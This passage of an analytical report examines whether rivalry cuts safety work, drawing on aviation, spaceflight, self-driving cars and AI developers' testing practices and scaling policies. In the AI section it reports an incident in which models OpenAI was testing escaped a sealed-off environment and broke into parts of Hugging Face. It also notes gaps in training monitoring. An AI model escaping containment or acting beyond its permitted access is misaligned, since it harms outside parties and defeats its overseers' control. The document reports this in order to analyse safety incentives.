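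De Havilland spent nearly three years test-flying the Comet before it carried paying passengers, compared with less than one year for the DC-10, so the company does not seem to have rushed the aircraft to stay ahead of American manufacturers. It had also tested a section of the cabin, which survived about 18,000 pressure cycles. But its engineers had earlier stretched the same section at much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal around its weak points. Production aircraft lacked this strengthening, and the two that broke up had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. More months of testing by the same method would probably have given the same false reassurance.

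The decision to resume flights after the January crash looks more hurried. The airline BOAC had grounded its Comets, then returned them to service on March 23 after dozens of modifications, although nobody had found the cause of the crash. A second Comet broke up 16 days later. The wish to protect Britain's lead in jets may have influenced the decision, but the public inquiry didn't blame anyone for it.

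Boeing benefited from arriving later, since the inquiry published its findings. The 707 had a thicker skin, with reinforcing strips to stop a crack from spreading. Boeing sold more than 800 of them, while de Havilland built only 114 Comets of all types. The 707 was also much larger and had better engines, so safety alone doesn't explain its success.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The Moon race was closer to winner-take-all than any contest between airliners, because the prize was mostly prestige. President Kennedy set the end of 1969 as the American deadline. On January 27, 1967, three astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad, less than a month before their planned flight.

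NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. NASA hadn't classed the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. NASA's review board also criticized the wiring and the amount of flammable material in the cabin. The spacecraft had arrived at the launch site with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers ordered another 623 after that.

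The unfinished work suggests that the schedule was too tight, and the schedule came from the race. But NASA had used pure oxygen on all 16 of its earlier crewed flights without a fire, so misplaced confidence may have mattered as much as haste.

The evidence of a skipped safety step is stronger for the Soviet Union's Soyuz 1. All three attempts to fly the new spacecraft without a crew had gone badly wrong. As the historian Asif Siddiqi recounts in *Challenge to Apollo*, Soviet leaders wanted a success after two years in which they had launched no cosmonauts and the United States had flown ten Gemini missions. They launched Vladimir Komarov in April 1967 without waiting for a clean test. The spacecraft's parachutes failed, and he died when it hit the ground. If Soyuz 1 had flown empty, the same failure would have killed nobody. (A popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults before the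 launch rests on much weaker evidence.)

In both countries, the government ran the race and also decided when its spacecraft were safe to fly, as Russia later did with its COVID-19 vaccine. Neither country flew another crew until October 1968. NASA still reached the Moon in July 1969 despite the long pause, although it helped that its rival had paused too.

### Starliner and the value of a second supplier

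In 2014, NASA's Commercial Crew program awarded fixed-price contracts to take astronauts to the International Space Station, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. NASA paid the companies as they passed agreed milestones, including safety reviews and test flights, so a company that finished second could still earn most of its money. SpaceX's Dragon carried its first astronauts in 2020, and Boeing's Starliner followed in June 2024.

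Several of Starliner's thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it temporarily lost some of its ability to maneuver. NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. Its two astronauts stayed on the station and returned on SpaceX's Crew-9 mission in March 2025, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. Without SpaceX's Dragon capsule, NASA would have had to use Starliner or find them seats on a Russian spacecraft. Starliner landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived in it, but NASA couldn't have been sure of that beforehand.

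The second supplier therefore made it easier to hold Starliner back once it was in orbit, but the wish for two seems to have made this harder before the launch. NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, found that the goal of having two suppliers sometimes led managers to put the program's survival ahead of safety, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). NASA had also let the propulsion system operate outside the limits engineers had qualified it for. Michigan Public (2026) reports that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

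The same wish affected how NASA described the failure. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency did not declare a serious mishap at the start because of internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program (ClickOrlando (2026)). Isaacman is not a neutral judge, because he had bought two private flights from SpaceX. But investigators had finished their report in November 2025, before he took over, according to Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*.

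By 2024, SpaceX had been flying astronauts for four years, so Boeing was no longer racing to be first. The pressure came partly from NASA, which feared being left with one supplier. Having two suppliers makes it easier for a buyer to reject an unsafe spacecraft only if the buyer is willing to rely on one.

### Flying became safer despite the rivalry

These disasters are a poor guide to how rivalry usually affects aircraft. Airbus's first airliner entered service in 1974, and Boeing and Airbus have dominated the market for large airliners since Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. During that time, flying became dramatically safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk in a 2024 study:

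| Period | Risk of death per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968 to 1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978 to 1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988 to 1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998 to 2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008 to 2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018 to 2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, even though the last period includes both MAX crashes. Rivalry between manufacturers therefore doesn't always make a product more dangerous over time. But the drop doesn't show that rivalry made flying safer, because better engines, navigation, pilot training and air traffic control all helped, and the risk might have fallen even faster without commercial pressure.

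Shared accident investigation probably did much to prevent repeated mistakes. Under an international agreement dating from 1951, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed it takes part. Investigators look for causes rather than someone to punish, and they usually publish what they find. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky for companies. Manufacturers can therefore learn from their rivals' crashes.

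Regulators then turn some of those lessons into certification rules for every manufacturer. After the Paris crash, the FAA required stronger floors or better venting on the DC-10, the L-1011, the 747 and the Airbus A300, so no manufacturer could save money or time by skipping work that its rivals did. The FAA also tightened its standard for the accidental opening of a door from "extremely remote" to "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean no more than one failure in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a worldwide fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

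How much liability contributed to safety is harder to judge. For decades, an international treaty limited what airlines owed the families of people killed on international flights, originally to about $8,300 per passenger, and flying became safer anyway. But the treaty didn't protect manufacturers, whose losses from a crash could be far larger. Airlines also had other strong reasons to avoid crashes, which could drive away customers and destroy an expensive aircraft.

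### When the regulator relied on the manufacturer

No regulator could have caught the Comet's weakness without a better test. The MAX is a clearer failure of certification, because Boeing knew things about MCAS that the FAA didn't. Part of the reason was that the FAA delegates some design checks to manufacturers' own employees, and in 2005 it gave manufacturers more control over this work.

Delegation can be safe. Flying became safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, who often know a design better than government engineers do. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

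An employee who reports a problem may delay a project that the employer badly wants to finish. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. At least four Boeing employees with that role knew about the simulator test in which the pilot took more than ten seconds to react, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. They hadn't necessarily broken any rules, because Boeing had no duty to share the test result. Another employee who represented the FAA had asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS.

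The FAA also depended on Boeing to identify which systems needed the closest examination. Boeing didn't classify MCAS as critical to safety. In March 2016, its managers approved a version that could move the aircraft's tail surface farther at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the new version. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial.

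In the earlier example of a product that needs approval, a company with a rival gained by fixing a defect only if the agency was more likely than not to find it. Delegation can push that likelihood below half for defects that the company knows about and would find costly to fix. The agency may still catch honest mistakes, which could be why the system worked well for so long.

Better information isn't enough if the regulator won't act on it. After the Windsor accident, the FAA knew about the defect in the DC-10's door but let McDonnell Douglas choose a voluntary remedy. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened before the fix was ready. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded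 the MAX before the FAA did. Regulators with less at stake in Boeing's success could provide a second check, but before the groundings they had mostly accepted the FAA's judgment of the design.

FAA employees have themselves criticized the agency's closeness to industry. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 54 per cent of respondents in its aircraft certification service said it delegated work inappropriately, and 56 per cent thought outside influence was affecting safety.

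A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. It also gives the agency more say over which of the manufacturers' employees act on its behalf. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates every other week, with the FAA issuing them in the weeks between.

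## Have AI developers reduced safety work because of rivals?

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can go on sale in the United States without a certificate from any agency. Federal review of new models is voluntary, so developers mostly decide how long to test and which safeguards to add. Critics accuse several of them of cutting safety work to keep up with competitors. To support that charge, critics need evidence both that safety work fell and that a rival was the reason. Most of the well-known cases have stronger evidence for one than for the other.

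### Shorter tests and late safety documents

In May 2024, OpenAI released its AI model GPT-4o. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. According to one employee, the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google.

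This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI shortened the tests because of a rival's schedule. It is less clear that the shorter tests missed anything that should have stopped the release. In its full assessment, published that August, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, and the company's rules allowed it to release models at that level.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months and said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

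Both accounts could be true. An automated test can do in an hour what used to take a person a week, so a shorter test period doesn't always mean less testing. But automation helps least with dangers nobody has thought to test for, which a tester might notice after two months.

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that May. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead it, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The broken promise is harder to blame on rivals, because a company with no competitors might also prefer products to safety research.

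Developers have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests.

| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 12 weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 3 weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None at launch |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 6 weeks later |

A developer that publishes a document late may still have run the tests. Google described its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate document because it wasn't one of its most advanced models. Still, people were using the models before outsiders could check the developers' work. The evidence that rivals influenced these decisions is weak, because none of the companies gave competition as the reason and the documents may have just been a low priority.

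### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' own safety frameworks tie safety to rivals much more directly. In them, a developer describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous and how it will respond. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As PC Gamer quotes it, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

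In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to its safety policy saying it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust "the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had done so. It could then lower its requirements only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it announced the change, and its safeguards remained "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune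 (2025) reports that critics singled out the clause.

Both clauses are based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. Suppose 100 criminals want an AI model's help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop all of them from using its model. If no other model is good enough, the safeguards prevent 100 attacks. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards and 90 of the criminals switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards prevent only 10 attacks, at the same cost to the company.

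This reasoning is much weaker for models that cause harm on their own. If OpenAI's model might attack a computer network without anyone asking it to, a rival's equally dangerous model doesn't reduce that risk, and a second unsafe model adds its own chance of disaster. The clause in OpenAI's framework covers both kinds of danger, although the condition about overall risk should rule out most uses of it for models that cause harm on their own.

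The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far a developer can lower its safeguards. If two developers both kept this promise, neither could cause the other to weaken its safeguards, because neither could go below the other's level. But a third developer that had made no such promise could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, and using it would have required a public announcement. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August the company said it would revise the framework. The clause is therefore evidence of what OpenAI was prepared to do because of a rival, not evidence that it cut safety work.

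Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and included a commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

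Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons in a statement quoted by Firstpost. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive saw little sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

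This is the clearest case linking a weaker safety commitment to rivals. But the company gave up a promise about the future, and according to the policy, the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen". In the same rewrite, the company added public risk reports and outside reviews of them, so some safety work increased.

The July 2026 version still contains commitments that depend on competitors. Most apply once a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

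| What competitors are doing | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, while it keeps a significant lead |
| All those close behind have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
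| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, and it describes the race that people worry about most. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover, but leaves the decision to its own judgment at the time. This resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer can take full safety precautions only with a large enough lead. A lead of a few months, which is about what AI developers have had over each other, might not count as significant.

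### Models and methods held back

Developers have also accepted delays and lost sales for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was unusually good at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. That June, the research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend.

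Anthropic therefore held back a model when it seems to have had a lead, as its policy would suggest. The restriction probably cost it some sales, but it also made the model harder for rivals to copy and drew a lot of attention. It was also brief. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI slowed down that summer after a more serious incident. In July, models it was testing escaped from a sealed-off computing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On August 7, it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. This may have been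 the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it checks. In September, it limited access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools, while acknowledging that this would block some legitimate security work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

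OpenAI paused while its closest rival kept going. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic said it didn't need one as long as it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In most race models, a competitor in OpenAI's position would have sped up.

The slowdown was limited, however. Under OpenAI's framework, the company is to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that level for Astra, and it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that during the restrictions "the compute moved rather than stopped". OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but didn't publish a figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the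 computing power used to investigate the incident had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

The incident also exposed a weakness that customers couldn't have seen. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests it had protected those products better than its research. Its monitoring of training and internal use also didn't cover some runs. This fits the view that companies are most careful where a failure would lose them customers. OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows whether it neglected these protections to keep up with a rival or just underestimated the danger.

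On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. By announcing together, the companies could share the credit without publishing anything an attacker could use.

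The statement shows that close rivals can hold back dangerous knowledge. But neither company sells cyberattacks, so they lost few sales by withholding the methods, and both depend on secure communications themselves. Delaying a profitable model for the public's benefit is a harder test of their restraint.

### Competing to look safe

Rivalry could also improve safety if customers and employees prefer developers they trust. Some evidence suggests that developers copy each other's safety practices. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that two of its new safety reports parallel Anthropic's and credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, the month Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, CyberMaterial reported that OpenAI was also planning a limited, phased release. Anthropic has explicitly committed to this kind of competition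 by promising to try to match a competitor's better safeguards.

Competition for staff may matter as much as competition for customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several of the company's senior safety staff had recently left. A developer that loses its best researchers to a rival may fall further behind than one that pauses for two weeks.

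Developers also publish more about safety than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Reputation and the law may each explain part of this increase. California and the European Union now require large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, and OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 explaining how it meets those requirements.

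A developer that cared mainly about its reputation would do the most safety work where outsiders could see it, and some of the evidence fits that pattern. The evaluation group METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, saw examples left out of the public version that suggested Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. OpenAI's unmonitored training runs were also invisible to the public. But these gaps could equally exist because a huge and fast-changing research operation is hard to monitor, and even a company that cared only about safety might leave that monitoring half finished.

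### Why the evidence doesn't settle the question

Bengio and colleagues judge that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risks. This describes an incentive but doesn't measure how much safety work developers have given up. In July 2026, employees of four leading companies went further and acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). They are well placed to know, but they were also arguing for limits on everyone.

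Many outside experts share their concern. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts estimated a 17 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Their definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safety measures in place, the estimate fell below 10 per cent, while the estimates for five other risks stayed above that level. These are opinions about the future, and news reports and public statements could have influenced them.

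The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that safety work has been adequate. METR agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models acting against their developers' intentions was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were reliable. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, a developer could have cut its safety work substantially without a visible disaster, and the same cuts would be more dangerous with a stronger model.

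No developer publishes consistent figures over time for how long it tests each model, how many people do the testing or how much it spends on safety. The available figures measure different things. OpenAI's 20 per cent for monitoring is a share of the computing power used by the activity it monitors, whereas its broken 2023 promise was for a share of all the computing power it had secured. Useful figures would show when testers first received a nearly finished model, how many hours and how much computing power they used, and which of the problems they found went unfixed.

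It is hard to show that rivals caused a reduction in safety work, because every leading AI developer is in the race. Hill and Stein could compare ordinary laboratories with genomics groups that cared less about being first. For AI, the next best approach might be to compare releases by the same company. If it tested less when a rival was about to launch than when it had a clear lead, and the models were similarly dangerous, competition would be the likely reason. GPT-4 had months of testing when OpenAI had no close rival, while GPT-4o had about a week just before Google's conference. But GPT-4 was also a much larger advance with less familiar risks, and two releases are too few to separate the explanations.

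### Three self-driving car companies

Self-driving cars also depend on AI, but investigators have examined their failures, and the race to develop them has a clearer winner. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be disabled whenever its own system was driving.

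The driver was looking at a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had no dedicated safety manager, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, removing someone who might have been watching the road.

Uber saw itself as in a race. Messages disclosed in a lawsuit by Waymo, Google's sister company, show that in 2016 Anthony Levandowski, who later ran Uber's self-driving program, told Uber's chief executive that they had to win and that coming second meant losing. But both men had left by the time of the crash, and the NTSB didn't name competition as a cause. There is strong evidence that Uber's safety was poor, but the evidence linking this to rivalry is circumstantial.

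Cruise, owned by General Motors, was competing with Waymo for passengers in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the accident for a side collision, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise briefed regulators, its staff played a video of the crash but didn't point out the dragging, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

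California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to deceive them. The *New York Times* gave competition a larger role, reporting that people inside Cruise blamed a culture that put speed over safety, and that the chief executive wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller rival Lyft. This is better evidence of a rival's influence than exists for Uber, but it comes from employees looking back after the crash.

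Neither company recovered its position. In a deal announced in December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving business to another company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora. General Motors (GM) stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market.

Waymo, which had expanded more slowly, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week by the end of 2025. A study by its own researchers found that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. But in December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

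Waymo was more cautious than Uber and Cruise and still won, but its caution may not be why. It began as a Google project in 2009, years before Uber or Cruise started working on self-driving cars, and its parent company could afford to wait for profits. It therefore had time to spare, like the secure leader Gilbert describes. Argo AI, another self-driving company, caused no disaster like Uber's or Cruise's, but it shut down in 2022 because Ford and Volkswagen no longer wanted to fund it.

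Cruise's punishment was also unusually quick and targeted. The crash had a known victim, the car had recorded it, and a state agency could withdraw Cruise's permits but leave Waymo's in place, so Waymo gained from its rival's failure. If an AI model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, investigators might never learn which model was used, and as of December 2026 no US agency had a comparable permit to withdraw.

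## Splitting the prize, licensing and open publication

A competitor's gain from rushing depends on the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's, not on the total. Narrowing that gap makes rushing less profitable, and it works without anyone having to detect a dangerous product first. A regulator that can withdraw a permit also discourages rushing by making it riskier, but it does need to detect the danger.

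Suppose two companies compete for 100 million dollars, and skipping a month of tests would raise one company's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. If the winner takes everything, skipping the tests is worth 5 million. If the loser gets 25 million, it is worth 2.5 million, and if the loser gets 40 million, only 1 million. An evenly matched company expects 50 million on average in every case, so sharing the prize doesn't make the contest less attractive to enter. The main drawback of sharing is that a smaller gap between the two payouts also lowers the reward for useful hard work.

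### How much sharing could slow an AI race

Gan calculates what would happen to three racing AI developers if a lead mattered more or less than in the main example. The second column of the table, worked out from the same formula, shows a developer's chance of winning when it is a year ahead of two equally placed rivals.

| Contest sensitivity | Chance of winning with a one-year lead | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
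|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 44% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Main example | 55% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Double | 75% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Halving contest sensitivity halves the contest's part of the racing hurdle, so the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 4.5 per cent a month.

Sharing half of the prize would have the same effect, because the hurdle depends on contest sensitivity multiplied by the prize's share of the industry's value. If each developer's ordinary business is worth 100, the prize in Gan's example is worth 300. If the developers agreed in advance to divide half of it equally, each business would be worth 150 and the winner would get an extra 150. The contested prize would then make up a quarter of the total instead of half, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. It would still be high because part of the prize is still contested and each developer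 still counts only a third of the danger it creates.

These figures depend on the same assumed level of danger as Gan's other results, and they don't cover how to make a lead matter less. One possibility is to make it easier for businesses to move their records and AI agents to a new supplier, so that a developer that arrives a few months late can still win their business.

### One winner or several

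Economists who study contests usually ask which division of the prize makes people work hardest. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) models contests in which contestants choose how much to gamble as well as how hard to work. A researcher might, for instance, pick an unusual method that could produce something either brilliant or useless. The paper proves that giving the whole prize to the best entry produces at least as much effort, on average, as any other division.

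Their formulas also imply that a single prize can lead to far more gambling. Suppose there are four contestants, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. They work equally hard whether the winner takes everything or the top three share the prize equally. But with one winner, entries range in quality from zero to four times the average, and half fall below half the average. With three equal prizes, no entry is more than a third better than the average, and only about 15 per cent fall below half of it.

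A sponsor who keeps only the best entry may welcome risk-taking by contestants, but it is more worrying if they all sell their products to the public. Kim and colleagues cite earlier theory and experiments in which more equal prizes made contestants take fewer risks.

*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) relates the best way to split a prize to how luck is distributed. If luck follows a bell curve, the leading contestants tend to finish close together, so a little extra effort can decide who wins, and a single prize works best. If luck has heavy tails, meaning that extreme results are fairly common, the best entry is often too far ahead for the runner-up to have caught it by working slightly harder. Prizes for lower places then give contestants more reason to try.

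If three contestants compete and luck follows a bell curve, splitting the prize between the top two cuts each contestant's gain from extra effort by half. If luck is heavy-tailed, so that the chance of exceeding a given result falls only with the square of that result, splitting the prize raises that gain by 25 per cent. Luck in AI research may be heavy-tailed, since one good idea can put a developer well ahead, but nobody has established that it is.

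Both papers analyze which division of the prize produces the most effort, not which produces the safest product. In a race, much of the extra effort may go into speed. If developers are already moving too fast, the public may be better off with a division that reduces their effort.

### Paying only for safe results

A sponsor can refuse to pay for anything below a safety standard. In the maturation model, a scientist whose rival may publish at a rate of 0.9 a year publishes after eight months, at a quality of 0.5. If work below a quality of 0.8 earned nothing, she would publish after 19 months, and her rival would have to meet the same standard. But she would still publish as soon as she reached 0.8, and too high a standard might deter her from starting. A standard also covers only what the sponsor can measure, so it does not prevent hidden faults.

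Buyers can set a standard and give contracts to several suppliers, as the US government did for COVID-19 vaccines and NASA did for crewed spacecraft. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion fund for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. A manufacturer whose vaccine met the fund's standard could earn a share of the money in proportion to the doses it promised to supply. Pfizer and GSK joined in 2010 and the Serum Institute of India in 2020. The Pfizer and GSK vaccines were already far along in development when the fund began, so the scheme is good evidence that a buyer can reward several suppliers, but not that doing so slows a race.

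Paying several suppliers usually costs more than paying one. A government could make a similar offer to every AI developer whose model passed a safety test, but only a very large order would matter to companies that earn most of their money from private customers.

### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers would promise to give away much of any extraordinary profits. Bova and colleagues added this promise to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.25.

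Let τ be the share of the prize that teams pledge and v the value a team places on a donated dollar compared with a dollar it keeps. The pledge multiplies enmity by:

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τv)

The numerator is the part of the prize that teams still compete for. The denominator is the value of the whole prize to the winner, including its donations. If teams value a donated dollar at 60 cents, the example gives:

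| Share pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 83% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Even the leader gains by pledging, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to it than the money it gives away. Its best pledge is 83 per cent, the smallest that leads to full safety.

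Bova and colleagues find that teams are more willing to sign a pledge when the race is more dangerous. In the more dangerous race, where teams already know who leads, they would agree to a pledge large enough for full safety if they valued a donated dollar at 20 cents or more. In a less dangerous two-team race, with an enmity of 0.5 and no clear leader yet, they would pledge the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at 60 cents or more.

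The clause fails if companies place no value on their donations (v = 0). Enmity then stays the same however much they pledge, because the pledge reduces the value of winning and the value of avoiding a disaster in the same proportion. Many shareholders may place almost no value on the donations.

The clause also has to cover every competitor, so Bova and colleagues suggest that it take effect only once all of them have signed. Even then, the winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise. A company may also drop its promise before anyone wins. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

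### Letting independent inventors share the market

Patent law widens the gap between winner and loser by design. If two companies independently make the same invention, the first to file can usually stop the other from using it. Thompson writes in IPWatchdog that companies in fields with many patent races file 53 per cent more patents and seem to patent in smaller steps instead of waiting for bigger advances. This fits the idea that the threat of losing a patent discourages companies from letting an idea mature, though these fields may differ in other ways too.

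Maurer and Scotchmer (1998), in *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, argue that anyone who makes an invention independently should be free to sell it, as trade secret law already allows. Suppose a monopolist would earn 100 million dollars. In one version of their model, two competing firms would earn 44 million each, and three would earn 25 million each. If research costs each firm 30 million and always succeeds, an exclusive patent attracts three firms, each with a one in three chance of earning 100 million. If every successful firm can sell, only two enter. Total research spending falls from 90 to 60 million, and the profit on each unit sold falls by a third.

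The model does not include timing, but these payoffs would reduce the pressure to rush. A firm that finishes slightly behind its rival earns 44 million instead of nothing, so it risks much less by running another round of tests.

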